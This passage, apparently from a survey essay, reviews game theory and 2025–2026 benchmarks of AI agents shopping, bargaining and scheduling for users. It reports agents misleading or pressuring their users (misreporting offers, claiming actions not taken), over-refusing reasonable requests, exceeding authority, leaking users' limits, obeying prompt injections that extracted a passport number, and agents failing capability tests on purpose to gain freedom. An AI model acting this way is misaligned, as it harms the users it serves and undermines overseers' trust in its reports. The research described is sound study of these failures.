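That system is much like a personal agent, and Dube describes delegation to such agents as the revelation principle put into practice. But the argument works only if the agent makes the move that is best for the user. To determine when honesty pays, Dube compares the payoff from telling the truth with the best payoff that any report could have led to. The difference is the most a user can gain by lying to their agent. This is nearly true by definition, but it shows that a rule can't guarantee honesty without some assumption about the agents that use it.

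If an agent bids whatever value its user reports, the user does best to report their true value in a second-price auction. In a first-price auction, an honest user would pay their full value whenever they won, so they would do better to report a lower one.

The result reverses when agents learn. In a companion paper, *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan analyse two agents that bid against each other thousands of times. Suppose the auctions are second-price, and each item is worth 0.4 to Ana and 0.5 to Ben. If Ana tells her agent the truth, it loses almost every time. If she says each item is worth 1, it learns to always bid more than 0.5, and wins.

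Ana would lose money if she paid 0.5 each time, but in the simulation she paid only about 0.27 on average, for a profit of about 0.13 per auction. Once Ben's agent always loses, it gets nothing whatever it bids, so it never learns to bid his full value. It keeps bidding a wide range of amounts below 0.5, and these bids set the price Ana pays. The auction is still strategy-proof for someone who chooses a bid against fixed rival bids, but that guarantee doesn't cover Ana's report, which influences thousands of bids by both agents.

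In a first-price auction, the winning agent overpays if it bids far above the loser, so the losing agent has a reason to keep raising its bid. The agent whose user values the item less ends up bidding about that user's value, and the other bids slightly more. The price is therefore close to what honest bidders would have paid in a second-price auction, and users have no reason to lie to their agents. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for two agents that rarely choose bids with poor past results, provided that their bidding settles into a stable pattern.

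Even this result doesn't extend to every first-price auction. When Kolumbus and Nisan considered two advertising slots, they found that one user would exaggerate as much as possible while the other understated somewhat. If both users valued clicks equally, these lies cut the auctioneer's share of the total value from 31% to 11%. Advertisers' software has time to learn in this way because it takes part in very long series of auctions. A user whose agent books one hotel room has less to gain from this kind of lie, because the agent doesn't have that time to learn.

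Restrictions on agents can also make honesty cost users money. Dube had 25 language models bid for a client in a first-price auction against a rival whose bid was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300. Dube told each model to maximise the client's expected profit, but software then reduced any bid above 40 to 40 plus 40% of the excess. For an item worth 200 to the client, the best bid was 100, and most of the models chose it, but the software cut it to 64. A client who claimed a value of 380 would get a bid of 190, which the software would cut to exactly 100. Dube found that exaggerating paid with all 25 models. The most profitable claim averaged between 1.2 and 1.8 times the true value, depending on the model.

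Dube proves that if a restriction moves an honest user's bid away from the best one, but users who lie can still get the best bid, then users have a reason to lie. A strict limit of 40 made honesty optimal for every model, but only by ruling out the best bid. Asking the models to pick the best bid from a list of permitted ones made honesty optimal for four of the five models tested, because the list included the best bid. A user's spending cap therefore works better as an instruction the agent considers when choosing a bid than as a filter applied afterwards.

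Language models can also exploit weak rules themselves. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested them in mechanisms that pair participants according to ranked preferences. One was the Boston mechanism, which considers everyone's first choices before anyone's second choices, so participants can sometimes do better by ranking a safer option first. Agents there that knew everyone's preferences and misreported their own got better matches. Under a more complex mechanism, misreporting often left agents worse off, even when it could have helped. Complexity may therefore discourage some lies without making honesty the best choice.

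### Claims that users can prove

An operator can also limit which lies are possible. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends the revelation principle to AI agents whose aims and abilities the designer doesn't know. These agents act as well as report, so the rules must ensure that an agent can't gain by lying, by disobeying, or by telling a lie that makes later disobedience worthwhile.

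Their model relies on an agent being able to fail a test on purpose but not to pass one that is too hard for it. Suppose a designer tests an agent before deciding what to let it do. If more capable agents have aims closer to hers, she can reward good results with more freedom, and does as well as if she had known everything about the agent from the start. If more capable agents have aims further from hers, she would want to restrict the ones that do well, so they would do badly on purpose. She can then do no better than to give every agent the same permissions, which requires no testing.

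The same asymmetry could help with the pool. Suppose the operator accepts a claim only with evidence, such as a record of how long similar jobs took. Ana can prove that she needs six hours, while Ben can prove that he needs three but not four. Ben could still withhold evidence and claim less, but he would lose half an hour for every hour he left out. He therefore does best by telling the truth, and Ana gets 6.5 hours and Ben 3.5.

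The weakness is that Ben might create the evidence by adding pointless calculations to his job until it really took four hours, and the operator might not be able to tell. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, considers problems of this kind over time, where private information changes and the designer may not see what the agent does after reporting. The designer can use later permissions and rewards as incentives, but these incentives must make honest reporting and good behaviour worthwhile together. Even a designer who knew all of an agent's private information could lose out because of the agent's hidden actions.

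When there are several agents, Bergemann and colleagues show that a designer could in theory secure any outcome by rewarding agents for accurate reports about one another. This works only if the agents' beliefs about one another are sufficiently distinct and the designer can raise their rewards without limit and without giving anything up. Bergemann and colleagues present this result only as a benchmark. A developer training several agents might have nearly that much control over rewards, but the operator of a shared calendar doesn't set the rewards for Ana's agent.

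### Choosing an agent sends a message too

A user can also communicate through their choice of agent. In Ao and Wu's *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), each user chooses between a "moral" agent, which can only cooperate, and one that leaves the user free to decide. Each user can see which agent the other has chosen, but not what the other person is like.

Pairs of strangers then face a prisoner's dilemma. In Ao and Wu's numerical illustration, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person gets 0 and the other gets 5. Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators get an extra 3 in satisfaction from mutual cooperation, so they would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. Without a moral agent, they will risk cooperating only if at least half of the population is like them.

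Suppose 40% of users are conditional cooperators and the rest are selfish. A conditional cooperator's moral agent reassures other conditional cooperators, who then cooperate as well. This raises from 1 to 6 the value of meeting one who uses an ordinary agent. But selfish users can exploit the moral agent, which lowers the value of meeting one of them from 1 to 0. The expected gain and loss balance when 70% of conditional cooperators have moral agents. Selfish users never choose a moral agent, because they would give up the chance to exploit others.

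Everyone then gets a higher material payoff than the 1 they would have had without moral agents, but users of moral agents average only 1.2, while selfish people average 2.12. Ao and Wu assume that preferences which bring higher material payoffs gradually become more common. Selfishness therefore spreads until only one person in six is a conditional cooperator, and at that point nobody wants a moral agent any more.

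This prediction about long-run preferences is more speculative than the rest of the model, since people's morals may not follow their material payoffs so closely. More immediately, a visible restriction, like an aggressive manager, can be worth having because of how others respond to it. Binding commitments between agents rely on the same effect.

The restriction has to be visible, though. If people can see which agent the other person uses in only 80% of cases, moral agents lose their appeal once conditional cooperators fall to about 21% of the population, instead of 17%. Ao and Wu point to the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard under which agents publish a card with details such as their provider and capabilities. The card doesn't yet certify what an agent will refuse to do, so others would still have to trust a user who claimed to have a moral agent.

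Moral agents can last if users are allowed to refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't have one. In one equilibrium, everyone chooses a moral agent and turns away people with ordinary agents, so even selfish people need a moral agent to take part. Everyone gets a payoff of 3, and selfishness has no advantage. Other equilibria still favour selfish people, so a right to refuse doesn't guarantee this result. The right also works only where users can choose whom to deal with. Ana's agent could refuse to buy from a seller whose agent is free to cheat, but it can't avoid sharing the clinic's website with Ben's agent.

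## Do today's agents stick to what their users asked for?

Today's agents usually keep to numerical limits their users set. They are less reliable at following looser instructions, keeping secrets and reporting back to their users. The game theory so far has mostly assumed that agents know and pursue what their users want. In 2026 several research groups tested that assumption by having language models shop, schedule and haggle for users whose wishes the researchers had set.

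### Dearer flights for richer users

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents advise rich and poor users differently. They ran 325,000 trials with 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families. In each trial, the agent searched a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or PhD programmes and recommended five. A user might ask simply for a flight, or for the cheapest one, the most comfortable one, or one under $200.

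The users were 32 invented people, all called Alex. Their finances, jobs, health, recent life events and neighbourhoods each had two possible values, and the 32 users covered every combination. Depending on the trial, the agent could look up the user's details in a profile, work them out from emails, or see nothing about the user. For example, one email about taxes mentioned either capital gains of $847,000 or wages of $31,400.

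Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every domain that gave reliable results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap. Averaged over all kinds of request, its recommendations cost wealthy users $198 more for a flight and $284 more a month for insurance. GPT-5.5's gaps were $92 and $122.

These gaps alone don't show that the agents served anyone badly. If two users ask only for a flight, the richer one may well prefer business class. Priyanshu and colleagues accept this, since they measured prices rather than user satisfaction. But the gaps came mostly from agents recommending more expensive options to rich users. Compared with their advice when they knew nothing about the user, the agents recommended flights that were $85 more expensive for wealthy users and $51 cheaper for poorer ones. Their insurance recommendations were $172 a month more expensive for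 wealthy users and $14 a month cheaper for poorer ones.

The evidence is clearer when the user asked for the cheapest flight. From the same list, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The cheapest flight cost $91. An average of five flights has to be somewhat higher than that, but the advice to poor users shows that the agent could have come much closer for wealthy ones. Agents rarely told the user that they had weighed the price against anything else. However, the gap between wealthy and poor users was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, so some models disregard this instruction far less than others.

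A price cap worked better. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap between rich and poor users nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, although not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that agents interpret "cheapest" in relation to what they think the user can comfortably afford, and that a specific number is harder to reinterpret this way. However, an agent can still respect the cap without mentioning the $91 flight.

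Users might also try hiding information from their agents. When the agents couldn't see the user's finances in the profile, the average gap for flights fell to between −$11 and $17, depending on the model. Hiding other details made little difference and sometimes widened the gap. When GPT-5.5 couldn't see the user's job, for instance, its insurance gap grew from $122 to $171 a month.

Hiding users' finances worked in large part because of how the experiment was designed. The 32 users covered every combination of traits, so the wealthy ones were no more likely than the poor ones to have a senior job or live in an expensive area. An agent that couldn't see their finances had no other way to tell the two groups apart. Real people's jobs, neighbourhoods and wealth tend to go together, so hiding their finances would probably protect them less.

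Emails can also reveal a user's wealth. When agents had only the user's inbox, the average gap for flights was about a third as large as with the full profile. Limiting how many emails an agent could open didn't reliably reduce the gap. Claude Opus 4.8's gap was $59 when it could open all ten emails but $248 when it could open only two. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that agents with limited access open the financial emails first, so they see nothing else that would weaken the impression of wealth.

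### What counts as loyalty?

Prices are weak evidence of whether an agent kept its user's secrets or stayed within its authority. Three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) measure these things more directly.

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, bases a benchmark called SovereignNegotiation-Bench on the legal duties of human agents. Suppose Ana wants a refund. She tells her agent never to accept less than £100, and to ask her before accepting anything under £130. The main score covers three duties:

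- **Loyalty:** the agent must not agree to less than £100.
- **Authority:** it must not accept £120 without asking her, or share a document that needs her approval.
- **Confidentiality:** it must not reveal her £100 limit, sensitive facts about her, or weaknesses such as being in a hurry.

An agent achieves "faithful success" if it breaches none of these duties and gets the right result, which means reaching an acceptable deal if one is possible and walking away otherwise. Liu reports honesty towards the user and persistence with stubborn opponents separately.

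The benchmark has 1,764 scenarios, including refund disputes, medical bills and private sales. Programs with fixed rules play the user and the other side, so every agent faces the same opponent. Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 1,435 of the scenarios. Their rates of faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%. A simple rule-based agent reached 92%, but Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios were built, so its score mainly shows that the tasks can be done.

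An agreement was a poor sign that an agent had done what its user asked. Of the 13,755 agreements that the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach. A company that counted every agreement as a success would have missed these breaches.

The models were much better at keeping to the user's limit than at keeping it secret. Fifteen of the 17 models agreed to terms worse than the limit in no more than 6% of scenarios, but the rate at which models revealed the limit ranged from 2% to 80%. Even Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which had the highest rate of faithful success, revealed the user's limit in one billing dispute. It asked for a credit of $165 but added that its client needed at least $145, and got exactly $145.

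To measure the loss from such disclosures, Liu added one sentence to the rule-based agent's messages, stating the limit. The agent's average share of the available gain fell from 70% to nothing. The fixed rules guarantee this, because they make the other side offer exactly the disclosed limit. Liu notes that language models often fail to exploit a limit they know, so the loss would often be smaller against today's agents, but it could well grow as they get better at bargaining.

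Agents exceeded their authority in 2% to 23% of scenarios, depending on the model. When users tightened their limit partway through a negotiation, 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met only the old limit. So an agent may understand a requirement at the start but fail to adjust when the user changes it.

In some scenarios, the other side's messages contained a prompt injection, which is text designed to make a model follow someone else's instructions. The models complied in 5% to 57% of these cases. In one case, the other side posed as an automated compliance check and asked for the customer's passport number and home address, and Gemma-4-12B supplied both.

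These results probably understate what the best agents can do. Liu tested no models larger than 120 billion parameters and no closed models from the leading companies, and switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning.

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* takes a different approach and measures how much an agent gets for its user. If a buyer would pay at most *b*, the seller would accept at least *s*, and they agree on a price *p*, the buyer's agent scores

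(*b* − *p*) / (*b* − *s*)

If Ana would pay up to £100 for a bicycle and the seller would accept as little as £60, a price of £70 scores 0.75. A second measure, due diligence, helps to separate skill from luck by recording how often the agent does what a careful negotiator would do, such as gathering information first and conceding only after trying better options.

Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on buying products and arranging meetings. The agents almost always completed the task, but when they bought products, their users paid nearly the most they were willing to pay. GPT-4.1 was neither careful nor successful in 95% of purchases, while the other three models were careful but unsuccessful in about 90%. The agents did better at arranging meetings, where each model was both careful and successful in more than half of the tasks.

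The very poor results for purchases depend heavily on the set-up, and the same model can evidently do badly in one version of a task and well in another. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, used an adapted version of the same tasks, mainly to train a small model to bargain. In that version, GPT-4.1 scored 0.80 for purchases and GPT-5.5 scored 0.985.

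Another problem with this measure is that the buyer's and seller's scores add up to 1, so two agents on opposite sides can't both do well. An agent that scores 0.985 represents its own user very well, but leaves the other user with almost none of the gain. Liu's three duties don't have this problem, because two agents can both stay within their users' limits, ask for approval when they should and keep their users' secrets.

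### Why refusing everything must not score well

If a test penalised only leaks and bad deals, an agent that refused to do anything would get a perfect score. That agent would be useless to its user, and the other person would miss out on deals that both people would have accepted.

In Liu's benchmark, an agent that never conceded anything achieved faithful success in only 13% of scenarios, mostly ones where walking away was the right choice. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) addresses the problem more directly with a benchmark called PrincipalBench. One of its categories contains only reasonable requests from the user, such as summarising the user's own notes, and the agent fails if it refuses.

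The other five categories cover ways an agent can fail its user. Suppose a user is selling a car for $15,000 and would accept $12,000, but doesn't want the buyer to know this. An agent might reveal the $12,000, give in to a lower offer under pressure, hint that the seller is eager, or put the secret in a written advertisement. The last category covers other people's secrets, such as the names of witnesses to an incident.

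Of the 13 models Li and Shi tested, nine failed at most 19.5% of the tests, one failed 46%, and three failed more than half: GPT-5-mini (53.6%), GPT-5 (71.1%) and Qwen3.5-27B (75.3%). These three wrongly refused or neglected a request in 67% of trials and leaked a secret in 3%. The nine best models wrongly refused or neglected a request in 14% of trials but leaked a secret in 12%, so the three worst models would have looked the most loyal on a test of leaks alone.

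The exact failure rates deserve some caution, because Li and Shi drew these tasks from a set that deliberately included many reasonable requests. But the split also appeared on 24 new tasks with a more even mix. There, the better group failed at most 24% and the over-cautious group at least 76%. (Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that handles phone disputes for its users.)

Agents seem to fail their users partly because they lose track of whom they are talking to. Li and Shi gave agents loyalty rules that told them to treat the other side as an untrustworthy stranger. In 9 of 12 test cases, the agent then refused a reasonable request from its own user. Labelling each message with who the agent was addressing cut the refusals to 3 of 12.

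The loyalty rules helped some models but made the over-cautious ones worse. Liu tried the same rules on Qwen3.5-9B, and they reduced the share of negotiations ending in a deal from 59% to 26%. There were fewer breaches, but faithful success fell by seven points.

Li and Shi argue that there is a structural trade-off between leaking and refusing, since neither better instructions nor the training methods they tried made both rare. Current models may face this trade-off, but the tasks themselves don't seem to require it. Liu's rule-based agent never revealed a secret and still reached a deal in 82% of scenarios.

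### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent can be loyal and discreet and still bargain badly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents benefit from knowing the other side's priorities. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each user cared more about some terms than others. A seller's agent that knew the buyer cared most about the colour could offer the colour the buyer wanted and ask for a higher price in return.

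Cosentino and colleagues ran 100 negotiations in each condition with the model Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. They scored each deal from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the user's ideal deal).

| Who knows the other side's priorities | Buyer's average score | Seller's average score | Talks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer's agent | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
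| Seller's agent | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both agents | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller's agent had the information, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error. There is no sign that the information helped the seller.

The agents understood what they were told, and in their written reasoning they usually identified the other side's priorities correctly and early. But sellers' agents tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. The final price also depended much more on the first price either agent mentioned than on how much the two users cared about price.

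Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to name something they wanted in return for each concession. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and when both agents were informed, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%. The agents could propose a sensible trade in one message but didn't build on it in the next.

The informed agents had the knowledge that Nash's bargaining rule assumes but lacked the skill it also assumes. When both agents were informed, the two users' combined score rose slightly, from 1.10 to 1.15, but the buyer got all the gain.

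The sellers' agents received a list of the buyer's priorities but not the buyer's limit, and a more skilful agent would have used the list against the buyer. These are weak grounds for concluding that buyers should tell sellers everything.

### What changes when the user takes part

In most of these tests, the agent receives its instructions and then acts largely alone. In practice, users often check on an agent, change their minds or approve the final deal. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11,200 negotiations with and without a user to consult, across eight models and seven games, such as haggling over a bicycle or dividing camping supplies.

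In half of the negotiations, both agents had written descriptions of what their users wanted and no one to consult. In the other half, one agent could privately question a user, played by the model GPT-5.6 Terra, and needed that user's consent to a deal.

Users who took part got payouts 13.7% higher on average. Their agents conceded in smaller steps and made five offers per negotiation instead of about three. However, the gains came from five games in which the agents divide a fixed amount between their users, so one user gained only what the other lost unless more of the negotiations ended in agreement. In the two games where both users could benefit by trading things they valued differently, taking part made no clear difference to users' payouts.

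The agents also became more likely to present a soft wish as a fixed demand, which Pan and colleagues call preference hardening. It rose from 2.9% to 17.4% of negotiations. One user described a figure as a strong target and told the agent not to turn it into a stricter limit, but the agent then told the other side that it was non-negotiable. Preference hardening had little connection with higher payouts.

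Preference hardening could do more harm in a shared deployment. If Ben's agent said he needed five of the computing pool's hours when he would only like them, his requirement would no longer appear compatible with Ana's.

Agents with a user also misled or pressured that user in 14.3% of negotiations. Most often, they misreported what the other side had offered or said. Some claimed to have done things they hadn't, or invented a reason to hurry. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

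Misconduct towards the other side, such as misstating earlier offers or threatening to turn to other buyers who didn't exist, rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. Negotiations with a user lasted longer, which gave agents more chances to misbehave, but this explained only about a third of the increase. Misconduct towards users or the other side had no measurable link with higher payouts.

Pan and colleagues also tried a passive user, who answered every question with a fixed message such as "I'll leave it to you". The payout gain vanished, but the agents still misled or pressured the user in 8.6% of negotiations and misbehaved towards the other side in 3.7%. In one case, an agent told its user it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, then blamed "the system". When users briefed their agents properly at the start and were passive afterwards, about half the payout gain returned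 and the misconduct hardly changed. It seems that users gain by giving their agents information, while much of the misconduct occurs simply because the agent has someone to report to.

The approval step, which should protect users, was one of the main points at which agents misbehaved. In a follow-up with four models, removing it cut misconduct towards users from 13.4% to 4.3% and barely affected payouts, but without it users would be unable to veto a bad deal. Letting users read the whole negotiation didn't reduce the misconduct, although an attentive user could then notice it.

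### How far do simulated users and model judges limit these results?

No real users took part in any of these experiments, and in some of them language models also played the other side or judged the results.

| Study | User | Other side | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priyanshu and colleagues | Written profile and emails | None | Prices |
| Liu | Program | Program | Fixed rules |
| Microsoft | Numerical preferences | Gemini 3 Flash | Formulas |
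| Li and Shi | Written briefing | Language model | Text matching and model judges |
| Cosentino and colleagues | Numerical preferences | Same model as the agent | Formulas; a model also read the agents' reasoning |
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | Same model as the agent | Formulas for payouts; a model judged misconduct |

The misconduct rates are more open to doubt than the findings about more expensive flights and leaked limits, because one model played the user and another decided what counted as misconduct. The findings about flights and limits don't depend on a model in either role, but their weakness is that the situations are artificial.

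In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played airline and shop customers in the same 165 tasks. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all their information at once and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, which made the tasks easier and raised the agents' success rates. They also rated the agents more generously than people did.

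In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate could also change by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. They compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

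Pan and colleagues repeated two of their games with two other models as the user. Misconduct of some kind occurred in 16% to 19% of negotiations, whichever model played the user. The results with the passive user are probably better evidence, since a fixed message doesn't depend on how well a model imitates a person. Real users might still provoke more or less misconduct than either kind of simulated user, for example by challenging an agent's reports or losing patience with its questions.

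Model judges need to be checked against human judgement. One of Pan's co-authors labelled 229 turns from 20 negotiations by hand, and the team compared four possible judges with these labels. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.90 out of a perfect 1 and the next best scored 0.46, so a different judge could have produced very different rates. In Li and Shi's study, three model judges agreed completely on 60 clear-cut cases. But on borderline answers from a small model that Li and Shi had trained, two judges agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

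Simulated users can also favour one agent over another. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated user gave more favourable feedback to a chosen agent. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of three existing sets of checks on simulators detected it. In Pan and colleagues' study, the user and the judge were both GPT-5.6 models, and so were the two agents with the lowest rates of misconduct towards users. That may be a coincidence, but confirming it would require real users and human judges.

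## Who gains and who loses when many agents share a market or a calendar?

Users with stronger agents usually get better deals, often at the expense of people with weaker ones. Users can also lose out because their agent takes the first offer it gets, or doesn't tell other agents how much a request would inconvenience its user. Experiments with whole markets and sets of calendars can show how these gains and losses are spread across a group of users, which tests of one agent's loyalty can't.

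### A market among colleagues

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a second-hand market called Project Deal for 69 of its employees. Claude asked each of them, in an interview of less than ten minutes, what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

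Anthropic ran three more copies of the market with the same people and belongings, but without exchanging any goods. In two of the four markets, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Anthropic could therefore compare what the same item sold for when different models handled the sale.

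On average, an Opus agent sold an item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and bought one for $2.45 less. Each gap was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. In one case, the same buyer and seller agreed on $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it, and $38 when Haiku did. These differences arose even though every user had the same $100 budget.

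The users barely noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. They also ranked their results from the four markets without knowing which models had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 ranked the Haiku result higher.

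Anthropic worries that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are weak evidence either way. With only 28 people, even a split of 19 to 9 wouldn't have been statistically significant by the usual standard. People may also have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. One agent bought its user the exact snowboard he already owned, which wouldn't show up as a loss in a comparison of prices.

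Some participants told their agents to be friendly, while others told them to bargain hard. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for higher prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions didn't pay less either. This comparison is less reliable than the one between models, because people chose their own instructions, whereas Anthropic assigned Haiku at random.

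The participants were also volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues. One asked for a friendly agent because he didn't want his coworkers to think of him as a haggler. The gap between strong and weak agents could be quite different among strangers, or between a shopper and a large company.

### What a weaker agent costs

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself.

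When DeepSeek-R1 represented both sides, the average discount from the retail price was 6.1%. Replacing the buyer's agent with GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, reduced the discount to 3.0%. Replacing the seller's agent with GPT-3.5 instead raised it to 17.4%. A weak agent hurt its user in either role, but it hurt sellers much more. In Project Deal, by contrast, buyers and sellers lost about the same amount. The difference may come from the known retail price. A buyer whose weak agent pays no more than retail can lose only the 6.1% discount, whereas a seller's weak agent can give away the whole profit margin and even sell at a loss.

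Weak agents also broke their users' limits more often. Buyers' agents accepted prices above their users' budgets in 0.4% (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.8% (Qwen2.5-7B) of cases, and sellers' agents accepted prices below the wholesale cost in 0.3% to 7.9%. Buyers' agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price. Some of these budgets were even below the wholesale cost, so the agent should have walked away. Users with the least money were therefore the most exposed to overspending.

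Agents for users with generous budgets tended to accept any price within the budget instead of pushing for a lower one, and some revealed the budget and then paid more than the retail price. The average discount was almost nine percentage points lower at the most generous budgets than at the tightest. Part of that gap is automatic, since an agent that respects a budget below the retail price can only buy at a discount.

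In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested newer models on a harder problem. A shop's agent and a supplier's agent negotiate how many units the shop will buy and the total price. The shop's agent knows whether customer demand is high or low, but the supplier's agent doesn't. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations.

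Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each agent makes the best move given its beliefs and updates them correctly when the other's offers reveal something. For example, a shop with low demand might ask for so few units that a shop with high demand wouldn't want to imitate it. The supplier can then infer that demand is low.

Rational agents would have needed 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98. They reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and, ignoring delay, achieved 95.4% of the greatest possible gain. Counting delay lowers this to 66.2%, compared with 96.4% in the equilibrium. The delay penalty, which Liang and Xu treat as a stress test, may be misleading in practice because software agents can exchange several offers in seconds.

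The agents had instructions to reject any deal that would lose their user money. At least one side accepted such a deal in 19.2% of negotiations for the companies' weakest models, 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the best. Most of these deals involved two older models that don't reason step by step before replying. Zhu, Sun and colleagues also found that weaker models are much more likely to break a user's firm limits.

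Across the experiments, stronger models also got better terms than weaker ones from the same company. The smaller GPT-5-mini got 35% of the gain when it bought from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52% as the buyer when they swapped roles. But the best models from different companies varied a great deal, and a model that bought well didn't necessarily sell well. This table shows the average share each one won against the other two.

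| Model | Share of the gain as buyer | Share of the gain as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max did better than GPT-5.2 as a buyer but much worse as a seller. When Qwen3-Max played both roles, the buyer got 91% of the gain. Anyone choosing an agent would therefore need to know how well it performs in the role it will play, which an overall ranking doesn't show. All three models are their companies' leading ones, so these results don't show that a weak model can beat a strong one from another company.

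Liang and Xu also told each agent how patient both sides were. Of the four factors they compared, patience had by far the most influence on how the agents divided the gain. They report that it accounts for 90% of the explained variation, but the four factors, which didn't include the company behind the model, explained only 15% of the total variation. Still, the effect contrasts with Project Deal, where telling an agent to be aggressive made no clear difference. A patience figure is part of calculating what a deal is worth, while an instruction to bargain hard may change little more than the agent's tone.

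Users in weak bargaining positions did better than they would have against rational agents. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, the buyer got 40% of the gain when models bargained, compared with 13% in equilibrium. When the buyer was much more patient, it got 71%, compared with 91% in equilibrium.

Knowing more than the other side, normally an advantage, could leave an agent with the smaller share of the gain. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), when only the seller's agent was fully informed, the buyer got more of the gain with all five models. The gap between the two shares was 41% of the available gain for Claude Opus 4.7 and 19% for GPT-5.5. When only the buyer's agent was fully informed, the seller got more. Sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations didn't benefit from knowing more either.

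### When one user's agent helps the others

Haggling over a price mostly moves money from one person to another, but when people value things differently, a good agent can find trades that benefit both sides. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, which the other two could accept or decline.

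Each group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An advisor suggested offers, a coach commented on the player's own offers, and a delegate acted for the player. Players could also choose to play without the AI. Only access to the delegate significantly increased the group's total gain. Players who weren't using a delegate also gained 21.6% more when others used one.

The same model provided all three kinds of help, and its proposals created more value than the players' own. But players often changed or rejected the advisor's suggestions, while the delegate's went straight to the group. Still, only 19% of players liked the delegate best, while 44% preferred the advisor. The result shows that a user without an agent can benefit from someone else's, but it comes from a simple game with no conversation between players, so it may not apply to ordinary purchases.

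*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that people with better agents may come to dominate those with worse ones, but argues that agents could also weaken the power that online platforms have over their users. Whether agents make people more unequal overall depends on both effects, and none of these experiments measures the second.

### Fast sellers and long lists

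Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated markets in which customers' agents look for a suitable business, exchange messages with its agent, receive offers and pay. The largest had 100 customers and 300 businesses. In the restaurant version, each customer wants between one and three dishes and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. A customer's benefit from a purchase is

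value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the restaurant meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. If a meal is worth $22 to Ana and costs $10, she gains $12 at a restaurant with the outdoor seating she requires and loses $10 at one without it.

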